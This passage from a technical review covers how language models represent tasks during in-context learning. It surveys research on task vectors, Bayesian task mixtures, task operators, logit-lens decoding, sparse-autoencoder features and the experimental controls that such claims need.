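Giving clear examples more weight is also what a statistician would do when working out which task produced the prompt. Yan and colleagues connect this kind of inference to the geometry of hidden states. They trained small transformers on sequences from biased dice, Markov chains (where each symbol depends on the previous one) and linear regression problems. For a model trained on $K$ tasks, they propose that the hidden state at position $t$ is approximately

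$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at position $t$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the current token $s_t$. The task vector $\theta_k$ is the average hidden state for long sequences from task $k$ minus the overall average, so the task vectors sum to zero. Each coefficient $\beta_{t,k}$ is close to the posterior probability of task $k$ given the sequence so far.

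Suppose three dice, A, B and C, are equally common in training and show a six with probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their task vectors are $\theta_A=(2,0)$, $\theta_B=(-1,1)$ and $\theta_C=(-1,-1)$. For simplicity, the model's input records only whether each roll is a six.

| Rolls so far | Probability of die A, B, C | Task part of the hidden state | Predicted chance of a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | $(0,\,0)$ | 0.33 |
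| One six | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | $(0.80,\,0.20)$ | 0.46 |
| Two sixes | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | $(1.35,\,0.17)$ | 0.53 |

After one six, for instance, the task part is $0.6\,\theta_A+0.3\,\theta_B+0.1\,\theta_C$. With more sixes it moves toward $\theta_A$, one corner of the triangle formed by the three task vectors. The model can make a good prediction without identifying the die, by averaging the predictions for all three dice with the same weights. Yan and colleagues prove that two more transformer layers are enough to turn such a hidden state into nearly the best possible prediction.

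In models trained on three tasks, the measured coefficients closely followed the true posterior probabilities. The formula worked best in the middle layers. In the last layers of the Markov model, the effects of task and token were no longer additive, and the formula explained only 52 to 60% of the variation in hidden states.

To test whether the model uses this triangle, Yan and colleagues also replaced the task part of the hidden states with a randomly chosen mixture and compared the output with the prediction that the mixture implies. The replacement reduced the KL divergence between the two from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. When they kept the same plane but assigned the corners to the wrong tasks or rotated the triangle, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20. The positions of the individual task vectors within the plane therefore matter too.

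### Recognising a known task or learning a new one

A mixture of known tasks can't represent every new task. Suppose the model from the example receives rolls from an unfamiliar die that shows a six 90% of the time. If it only recognises known tasks, it will assign almost all the probability to die A and predict a six with probability of about 0.6. To do better, it has to estimate the probability of a six directly from the rolls.

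Yan and colleagues call these two modes task retrieval and task learning. To see which mode a model uses, they trained models on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and up to 1,024 rare tasks, which shared the other 10%. They compared each model's predictions with those of an ideal retriever, which considers only the training tasks, and an ideal learner, which allows for any task of the same type. With few rare tasks, the models' predictions were closer to the retriever's, but as the number of rare tasks grew, the predictions moved toward the learner's and the models did better on new tasks.

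Adding rare tasks also reduced the data for each one, so either change could have caused the switch. When Yan and colleagues held the data per rare task fixed, the switch disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network wider or training it for longer only delayed the switch. It therefore seems to happen because the model sees too little data from each rare task to memorise it, not because the network runs out of capacity.

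Task learning needs directions outside the span of the known task vectors. Three vectors that sum to zero span at most a plane, while the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent ways. In models trained on many rare tasks, the hidden states for new tasks were nearly orthogonal to the plane of the common tasks. This alone is weak evidence, because small subspaces of a large space tend to be nearly orthogonal. Stronger evidence is that the directions for new tasks started inside the plane early in training and left it only as the model became able to learn new tasks.

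The strongest evidence comes from disabling each subspace separately. The table shows the resulting loss as a percentage of the model's gain from context. At 100%, the whole gain was lost, and above 100%, the model did worse than it had without context.

| Model | Disable the task-vector subspace: common tasks / new tasks | Disable the orthogonal subspace: common tasks / new tasks |
|---|---|---|
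| Dice | 211% / 12% | 4% / 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% / 13% | 2% / 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% / −1% | 3% / 85% |

This is a double dissociation, in which each intervention damages one ability and largely spares the other. Yan and colleagues found the orthogonal subspace by searching for directions that rare tasks depend on, so the damage to new tasks is partly a result of how they chose the subspace, but this doesn't explain why common tasks were spared. Disabling random subspaces of the same size outside the task plane caused only 2 to 3% damage to new tasks.

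### Evidence from pretrained models

Nobody knows every task a pretrained language model was trained on, so researchers can't calculate a true posterior. Yan and colleagues instead used 12 familiar word tasks, such as antonyms and English to French, and made unfamiliar versions by applying an unnatural transformation to the inputs or the answers. They tested 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In all except Gemma-3-4B, hidden states for familiar tasks moved toward the matching task vector as demonstrations accumulated, while those for the altered tasks stayed nearly orthogonal to the familiar ones.

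Yan and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three invented personas, followed by a cue to write another. The coefficient on the correct persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128, at which point the other two were near zero. A second model showed the same pattern. This looks like a posterior probability responding to evidence, but other ways of accumulating evidence would also make the coefficient rise. Yan and colleagues describe all their evidence from pretrained models as observational, because they didn't change those models' hidden states to test the effect.

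Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, did intervene in a pretrained model. Their theory replaces the list of known tasks with a continuous family. A regression task has a weight vector $w=U\beta$, where $U$ contains a few fixed directions and $\beta$ gives the task's position along them. The model has to estimate only $\beta$, so the main part of its error depends on the number of these directions, not on the input's dimension. With normally distributed noise, the best estimate of $\beta$ is again a posterior average, so the theory is also Bayesian.

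To look for such a subspace, Tang and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on prompts for 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. At layer 30, they selected the directions in the hidden state that varied most closely with the expected outputs, which came to 68 to 73 out of 4,096. They then ran the model on prompts with corrupted demonstrations and replaced different parts of the hidden state with values from a run on the correct prompt.

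| Part of the hidden state replaced | Accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

Correct prompts gave 66.0%. In another test, Tang and colleagues inserted values from a prompt for a different relation, and the model followed that relation 58.8% of the time. It did so 2.3% of the time with a random subspace of the same size, and 3.3% of the time with a subspace from an unrelated task.

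The subspace is clearly important for the output, but it may not represent the task. The correct and corrupted prompts ended with the same query, and layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model. By then the hidden state may already contain the answer, so the replacement could be copying the answer "Paris" rather than the task "name the capital". A good test of whether these 73 directions carry the relation would be to take the values from a run with an unrelated dummy query, as Hendel and colleagues did.

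*Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) reports another sign of low-dimensional structure. Lee and Vijayan reduced the hidden states of six models to 30 principal components, the directions of greatest variation. Along the best components, an answer token's position was close to a linear function of the positions of its query and separator tokens. Disturbing the last separator along the three best components changed the answer in at least 70% of prompts in 11 of 12 comparisons, compared with at most 25% for the three worst. But many words can share a position along one component, so the fit doesn't show that the model finds the answer by this calculation.

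### Contexts that no vector can summarise

The mixture formula assumes that once the task is known, the model needs only the current token to predict the next one. Dice and first-order Markov chains have this property. Yan and colleagues found the formula also extends to chains where the next token depends on a fixed number of recent tokens, and they tested this for up to ten tokens.

They then trained a model on tasks for which one fixed value per task is not enough. Each task was a balanced string of 20 brackets, scattered in order among random background tokens. The hidden state couldn't settle to one value per task, because the next bracket depends on how much of the string has already appeared, even when the string is known.

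The model had stored the whole sequence of brackets so far, not just a short summary such as the number still open. That number would be the same for "(()" and "()(", which both have one open bracket. It left 58 to 84% of the variation in hidden states unexplained, while the full sequence left only about 3%. At positions that required matching a distant bracket, the task and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation.

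An average of these hidden states would mix many stages of the string, so injecting it couldn't give the model the information it needs to predict what comes next. The obstacle in two-way tasks is different, because a rule for swapping upper and lower case is short and doesn't depend on how far the model has got. Programming and long arithmetic may be more like the bracket task, since the next step often depends on exact details from much earlier.

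### Whether training produces a vector at all

Even when a short summary of the task exists, a model doesn't have to store it in one place. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on synthetic tasks to see when a task vector forms. In a three-layer model trained on linear regression, injecting the vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, which was better than random guessing (about 1.2) but worse than ordinary prompting.

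The vectors were often weak. In models with more layers, information about the task tended to spread across the layers, and in an eight-layer model the vector worked hardly better than guessing, even though the model could still learn from demonstrations. The prompt format also mattered, as Yang and colleagues found no task vector when they trained models with an arrow token between input and output. Linear transformers form their blended demonstration at that token, possibly because they had information about each token's position, which these models lacked.

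They could also produce a strong vector deliberately. Their training loss adds a second term to the usual one:

$$\ell\big(M(P_i),\,f(x_{i+1})\big)+\ell\big(M(x_{\text{test}};\tau),\,f(x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

The first term trains the model $M$ to answer a query after $i$ demonstrations of the task $f$. The second trains it to answer another query with no demonstrations, using only a hidden state $\tau$ taken from a chosen layer of the first run. With a middle or late layer, the vector performed almost as well as the demonstrations, and ordinary prompting was no worse. The models also did as well or better on some prompts unlike those in training, such as prompts where the task changed partway through. So even if a task's vector performs poorly, it may still be possible to store that task in a vector.

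### Replacing the vector with an operator

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show that demonstrations do more to an attention head's output than add a fixed vector. A head's output is an average of information from earlier tokens, weighted by attention. If $u'$ is the output with the demonstrations hidden and $u$ is the output with them visible, then

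$$u=w\,u'+b$$

Here $w$ is the share of attention that stays on tokens outside the demonstrations, and $b$ is the information the head collects from the demonstrations. The equation is exact for any single prompt because it only splits the average into two parts, and attention to the demonstrations reduces the weight on every other token by the same factor.

Suppose a head's output is one number, $u'$ without demonstrations and $u = wu' + b$ with them, where $w=0.2$ and $b=4$. A query with $u'=1$ gives $u=4.2$, so the demonstrations add 3.2. For a query with $u'=3$, the correct output is 4.6, but adding the same 3.2 would give 6.2. Keeping both $w$ and $b$ lets the change depend on the query.

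A task operator stores these two quantities for every head, layer and type of token, averaged over a set of prompts. The averages only approximate the values for a new query, but Xiong and colleagues found that the values varied little between prompts for the same task. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. Reverse and Deduplicate are sequence tasks, and GSM8K and MATH500 are sets of math problems.

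| Task | No demonstrations | Saved hidden state | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Uppercase | 0.0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse | 0.0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Deduplicate | 0.0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
| MATH500 | 19.0% | 26.0% | 22.4% | 50.6% | 61.2% |

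The operator does best on every task here among the methods that don't keep demonstrations in the prompt, with the largest gains on Reverse and MATH500. When demonstrations don't help, the operator generally doesn't either. On MATH500, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scores 27.6% without demonstrations, 28.8% with them and 25.4% with the operator.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from using a map instead of a vector. In Qwen3-4B, Xiong and colleagues applied the operator only to the fixed words of the prompt. With only the scaling $w$ or only the shift $b$, translation and uppercase both fell to 0%, while using $w$ and $b$ together gave 67.2% on translation and 100% on uppercase. But a function vector, which only adds a shift, scores 94.5% on uppercase in the same model. The failure of $b$ alone must therefore depend on adding the shift at so many places at once.

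The operator also acts on more tokens than the other methods. On Reverse, it scored 7.8% when limited to the fixed words and 39.1% when it could also act on the query and the generated answer, so most of its advantage on that task depends on the extra tokens. A fairer test would compare the operator with vectors placed at the same tokens.

### A test that could separate the two explanations

In both explanations, the task representation is a weighted sum, so the finding that function vectors are close to sums over demonstrations fits both. Both are also consistent with the failure on two-way tasks. If the vector is a blended demonstration, the rank-one limit explains the failure. If the vector is a mixture of known tasks, the model may have no task vector for "swap the case" and may divide the probability between "make uppercase" and "make lowercase". Injecting that mixture would produce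 the right letter but not reliably in the right case, as happened with LLaMA.

A better test would make a two-way task familiar by training a transformer on case-swapping as one of a few common tasks, then extracting its vector and injecting it. If the rank-one limit applies, the vector should still fail, however much the model has trained on the task. If the vector selects a task the model has already learned, it should work, because the later layers can learn to carry out the swap when the vector is present.

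Yang and colleagues' experiments include something close to this, a family of tasks that multiply a number from 0 to 999 by 1, 2 or 3, add 0, 1 or 2, and take the remainder after dividing by 1,000. Each number is a separate token, so a rank-one map couldn't produce the right output for all of them. With the extra training term, the injected vector still came close to the accuracy of ordinary prompting. This favours the view that a vector can select a complicated rule that the model has already learned. But these models were trained specifically to use such a vector, while the linear combination conjecture is about vectors that form without such training.

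Task operators could narrow down why task vectors fail in pretrained models. None of the eight tasks in Xiong and colleagues' study mixes a mapping with its inverse, as case-swapping does. If an operator handled case-swapping in the same model where a vector fails, the demonstrations' effect would be reusable without them, and the failure would come from compressing that effect into one vector at one token.

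## What task vectors reveal about a model's workings and abilities

Saying that a vector is a model's representation of "opposite" combines three separate claims. The first is that a classifier can decode the task from the vector, meaning it can tell that the vector came from antonym prompts. The second is that the vector causes the model to produce antonyms, which can be tested by injecting it. The third is that a person can inspect the vector and see what it means.

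Any of these can be true without the others. A model might store task information in a part of the hidden state that later layers never use. A classifier could then decode the task from that part, but changing it would not affect the output. A vector might also trigger the right computation in later layers but look like noise to anyone who inspects it.

### Where in the prompt a transferable vector forms

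In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a task can be decoded from the hidden states of certain tokens and whether those same tokens' states cause the model to perform it. They gave three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, prompts made of alternating "Q:" and "A:" lines. The letters, colons and line breaks are the same for every task, so any difference between tasks in these tokens' hidden states must come from the surrounding text.

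For each of these format tokens, they trained a linear classifier to tell which of 14 simple tasks the prompt contained. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. They also copied the token's hidden state into the same position in a prompt without demonstrations, to see whether the model would then perform the task.

After one complete example, the classifier identified the task almost perfectly at every format token. But for most tasks, only the hidden state at the last colon, just before the answer, made the model perform the task; those from the other format tokens gave accuracy close to zero. Recognising vocabulary, such as the country names in prompts about capitals, can't fully explain the classifier's accuracy, which stayed high on a group of tasks with shared vocabulary.

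The model can use some of the information at the other tokens, but only when it is moved to a different position. Li and colleagues partly restored the task by injecting the hidden state from the colon after "Q" at the colon after "A".

Vectors from longer prompts worked better on 12 of the 14 tasks. The exceptions were two tasks that involve counting the colours or the fruits in a short list. On these, even a vector from 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy the model reached with the demonstrations in its prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it may not condense into a single hidden state.

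They also tested tasks with several parts. In some, the model repeated one operation, such as giving antonyms for three words, and in others it had to apply a different operation to each word. One injection was sometimes enough for the whole answer when the operation stayed the same, but usually only for the first part when the operations differed. Vectors for the later parts formed at the commas before them, but injecting these vectors only at the commas didn't restore the full task. A hidden state read just before the answer may therefore reveal little about what the model will do later in that answer. The main results also held for three Qwen3 models.

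### Working vectors that look like noise

A classifier needs training data, so researchers often use a simpler tool called the logit lens. It takes the hidden state $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ and applies the model's own final step, as if there were no more layers:

$$\hat y_\ell=\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a preprint by Nadaf (2026), counts an answer as readable if its first token has one of the ten highest scores. This tests whether the lens can recover the answer itself, whereas the previous experiment only tested whether classifiers could identify the task.

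Nadaf tested 12 tasks in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, with eight wordings of the prompt for each task. Nadaf calls the vectors function vectors but computes them from whole hidden states rather than selected attention heads. Each vector is the average hidden state at the last token of 15 prompts with demonstrations, minus the average for the same queries without demonstrations.

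Before running any models, Nadaf registered an expected accuracy range for each task. The table compares these ranges with the six models' average accuracy after adding the vector.

| Category | Task | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word knowledge | Antonym | 45–60% | 81% |
| | Synonym | 20–40% | 43% |
| | Category of a thing | 25–45% | 51% |
| Facts | Country to capital | 40–65% | 67% |
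| | English to Spanish | 25–50% | 86% |
| | Colour of an object | 30–55% | 57% |
| Grammar | Past tense | 35–55% | 91% |
| | Plural | 30–50% | 96% |
| Characters | Capitalise a word | 0–5% | 47% |
| | First letter | 5–20% | 63% |
| | Reverse a word | 0–8% | 13% |
| Rewriting | Reverse the sentiment | 0–5% | 11% |

All 12 results are above the predicted range. The scores are somewhat inflated because they use the best layer and injection strength for each prompt wording. The first-letter result also depends on lenient scoring, which accepts any output that contains the right answer, so a model that repeated "apple" would get credit for the letter "a".

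The hardest tasks were reversing words, where average accuracy was below 10% in four models, and reversing sentiment, where it was below 10% in three. Average accuracy was also below 10% for capitalisation in both Mistral models and for naming a thing's category in the base Llama model.

Counting any score above 10% as a success, Nadaf found that the vector could steer the model to the answer when the lens couldn't read it in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model. The reverse, which Nadaf had expected to find, occurred in only 3. Both succeeded in 58 combinations and both failed in one. Another table in the same paper counts 14 cases where only the vector worked. The gap was especially large for capitals in the base Llama model. With the best prompt wording, the vector gave 88% accuracy, while the lens found the answer at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

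This gap is weaker evidence of a hidden mechanism than it looks. The 5.6% was measured without the vector, when the model names the right capital only 8% of the time, so the lens has few correct answers to detect. Nadaf also applied the lens after injecting the vector, and the figure rose only to 7.8%. But at the last layer, the lens gives essentially the model's own next-token prediction, so it should have shown the capital if the steered model were about to name it.

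A difference in scoring could explain the puzzle. Steering with the vector counted as a success if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens's score depended only on the next token. The steered model may often have begun with another word. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, by contrast, injecting the vector for object colours raised the lens's score from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that vectors work through different mechanisms in different model families, but the models could also differ only in how they begin an answer.

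Nadaf has better evidence that people can't read the vectors themselves. When Nadaf applied the lens directly to each vector, correct answers made up only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens on average, depending on the model. Even the past-tense vector, one of the most effective, gave fragments such as "deo" and "aber". The first-letter vector produced single letters, but not specifically the right ones. These results fit Todd and colleagues' view that a function vector only triggers a procedure.

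Comparing the directions of two vectors is not much more useful. Nadaf tested whether a vector from one prompt wording would work with another. For the base Llama model, changing the wording lowered past-tense accuracy from 89% to 79% and left antonym accuracy at 74%. Once the task was known, the cosine similarity between the two wordings' vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in transfer accuracy. Someone who wants to know whether a vector works has to inject it and check the answers. Nadaf warns that safety monitoring based on the logit lens could miss a vector that is changing a model's behaviour.

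### Breaking a task vector into features

Another way to interpret a task vector is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. For example, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears.

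Applying an autoencoder directly to task vectors worked poorly. In Gemma 1 2B, it produced more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector had less effect than the original. A task vector averages hidden states from many prompts, so it differs from the individual hidden states the autoencoder was trained on.

Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjust the features' weights $\theta$ by testing the vector they produce. They inject it into prompts without demonstrations and minimise

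$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}(\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|_1$$

The first term is high when the model gives the right answers low probability, and the second pushes most of the weights to zero. This removed about 70% of the active features in Gemma 1 2B while keeping or improving the vector's effect.

This loss does not keep the new vector close to the original, so the procedure might find features that perform the task in some other way. Kharlapenko and colleagues looked at when the features are active in ordinary prompts with demonstrations, which is better evidence that the model normally uses them. They found two types of features. Execution features have 89.8% of their total activation on the arrows, where the model is about to answer. Detection features have 96.8% of theirs on the answers in the demonstrations, where an example of the task has just been completed.

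In Gemma 1 2B, detection features work best at layer 11 and execution features at layer 12. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed a task's strongest detection feature, the matching execution feature usually became much less active. They kept the attention patterns fixed, so the effect came from a change in the information the attention heads carried, not in where they attended. This suggests that finished examples activate detection features, attention carries that information to the arrow, and execution features then prepare the answer. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and changing a verb to its "-ing" form.

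Most execution features improved only one task when injected, but translation tasks shared some of theirs. The features don't account for everything the model does, however. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured how much of its performance a selected set of features preserves:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the performance measure, $C$ is the selected set, $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all candidate features removed. A set of 500 nodes, each a feature on one type of token, had an average faithfulness of 0.6. The search covered only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18, so this figure leaves out the early layers. Disrupting a task required removing several hundred nodes, and several features often seemed to compete for the same role. A readable feature such as the one for opposites is therefore only part of how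 the model finds an antonym.

### How clearly a model encodes a task

If a model has to recognise a task before it can perform it, the quality of its task representation might predict its accuracy. Han, Song and colleagues first studied this in a small transformer trained on regression problems, in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024). Each input has 16 numbers, but only four affect the output. These four form one of four non-overlapping groups, and the model has to infer which group matters from examples. Without noise, a model that knows the group can solve the problem from 4 examples, while one that doesn't may need 16.

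Early in training, the hidden states for all four groups overlapped. One group then separated from the rest, and the model's error on that group fell sharply. The other three separated later, again as the model's error on them fell. So the model learned to tell the groups apart at about the same time as it learned to use the distinction.

Han and colleagues checked that the hidden states affect the predictions by replacing those at layer 5 with another group's average. While three groups still shared a cluster, swapping averages among them did little or no harm, but swapping between clusters greatly increased the error. At the end of training, using any wrong group's average made the predictions much worse.

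Han and colleagues tested language models with 2 billion to 70 billion weights on 12 tasks. Six involve finding the first word of a given type in a sentence, such as the first noun, and six apply a logical operation to two binary numbers. Tasks within each set have similar inputs, which makes it harder to identify the task from vocabulary alone. They report that models perform better when the task is easier to infer from their hidden states. Fine-tuning early layers improved task encoding and accuracy more than fine-tuning late layers, which suggests that some errors come from failing to recognise the task.

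A model can also perform several tasks well without encoding them separately. In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained a transformer on four families of regression problems. It learned three of them, but its hidden states for those three overlapped heavily. Removing attention heads one at a time showed that the three families depended on many of the same heads, so the model probably used one procedure for all of them and had little need to distinguish them. Poor task encoding is therefore a warning sign mainly when the tasks need different procedures.

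### A library of task vectors

In *ELICIT*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) use task vectors to improve a model's answers without putting demonstrations in the prompt. For each of 20 tasks, they build ten prompts with 16 demonstrations each and save the last token's hidden state at every layer. They use separate validation examples to find which layer works best. This gives a library of 200 entries for each model.

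A small trained classifier scores how well each query matches each stored prompt. If no score is high enough, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the system uses the vectors of the ten best matches. In tests with Llama 3 8B, adding a stored vector at twice its original strength worked well on a wide range of tasks.

Across the 20 tasks and four models, the library improved average accuracy by 11.4% over prompts without demonstrations. With a library of only mathematics vectors, Mistral's mathematics score rose from 2.6% to 21.3%, while its scores in other areas stayed the same or improved slightly.

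A few vectors taken from prompts are unlikely to have taught Mistral mathematics, so the model must already have had much of the ability they brought out. But its starting score of 2.6% could mean that it often gave its answer in a form the test didn't accept. If so, part of the gain may come from following the expected format rather than from recovered mathematical ability.

### What a failed vector means

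A vector that restores performance on new inputs is good evidence that the model already had the ability. In Nadaf's experiments, the vectors also tended to work best on tasks that the models could already partly do without demonstrations. The correlation between scores with the vector and scores without demonstrations ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across the six models.

A vector that fails is much harder to interpret. It may come from the wrong layer, fit the prompt's format poorly, or leave out information that the model spreads over several tokens. Comparing the vector with ordinary prompting helps show whether the model lacks the ability. The instruction-tuned Llama model reversed 47% of words correctly with five demonstrations, but only 18.5% with the vector. None of the six models scored above 5% on reversing sentiment with demonstrations, so the vector's failure there is less surprising.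 As with reversing words, ordinary prompts did better than the vector on the two-way tasks in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*.

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) provides a clearer example. Given a sentence such as "I do not call customer service often," one task is to find the negation word, here "not", and the other is to find its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. The test sentences combined words in ways the demonstrations didn't, although the models might have seen some of the sentences in training. The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations, along with a simple baseline.

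| Task and form of the answer | GPT-J 6B | Qwen3-4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Scope: copy the affected words | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Scope: put brackets in the sentence | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Scope: give the last affected word | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Scope: mark every token 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

All four forms of the scope task require the same understanding of the sentence, so Qwen's drop from 76% to 32.6% when it only has to give the last affected word must be related to the form of the answer. A test with just one format could easily underestimate the model's ability to handle negation.

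Yanaka and Yamamoto then replaced the demonstrations with function vectors or saved hidden states, testing only sentences that the model had already solved with ten demonstrations. For finding the negation word, the vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen. For scope, they reached only 0 to 50%, depending on the model, the format and the type of vector. Saved hidden states generally did better than function vectors on scope.

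The success on negation words doesn't show a deep understanding of negation either. All the target words were "not", "no" or "n't", and the simple baseline did about as well as the models. The vector might only make the model copy whichever of these words it finds.

The same reasoning applies to forgetting. Suppose a model translates well, but translates poorly after further training on legal documents. One could extract a function vector for translation before the legal training and inject it afterwards. If the model then translates well again, it had kept the skill but stopped using it when asked. If the vector doesn't help, the skill may be gone, or the training may have changed the hidden states so much that the old vector no longer fits. Extracting a new vector from the retrained model would help only if that model could still translate with demonstrations in its prompt.

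### Controls that a claim needs

Any large change to a hidden state can alter a model's answers, for example by making its usual first word less likely. Researchers should therefore also inject, as a control, a random vector of the same length as the task vector at the same layer and token. The length has to be matched within each model because typical lengths differ between models. In Nadaf's study, the average was 283 in the base Gemma model and 9.7 in the base Mistral model.

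A vector from the wrong task is a stricter control than a random vector because it may still make the model give a one-word answer. If a synonym vector improved antonym accuracy as much as the antonym vector did, the improvement would have little to do with opposites. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran this control by injecting each task's features into prompts for every other task.

Researchers also need to use separate inputs for extracting a vector, choosing its layer and strength, and measuring its final accuracy. When they try dozens of layers and several strengths, the best combination will look good partly by luck. Li and colleagues chose the layer using 50 queries and measured accuracy on the rest.

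Testing the model on unrelated tasks and ordinary text can show whether the vector has a specific effect or disturbs the whole model. Wang and colleagues found that stronger injections improved average accuracy on their 20 tasks but made Llama 3 8B worse at predicting Wikipedia text. The same check works when researchers remove features. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed enough nodes to lower one task's faithfulness to 0.3, the damage to other tasks was mostly limited to closely related ones.

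Claims about decoding need a control too, because a classifier can learn the answers without finding them in the hidden state. Nadaf trained a small neural network to predict the colour of an object from a model's hidden states. The right colour was among its top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time. But a second network, trained with the colours randomly reassigned to objects, scored 88 to 99%. So few colours are common that a network can score this well by guessing the most frequent ones.

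Finally, a claim about a task should hold across different prompt wordings. Just as a familiar template can hide interference between merged models, a single wording can make a vector look much better or worse than it usually is. In the base Llama model, Nadaf's antonym vector scored 92% when the prompt began "Given the word" and ended "the antonym is", but only 10% when the query word came first, followed by "has the opposite meaning of".
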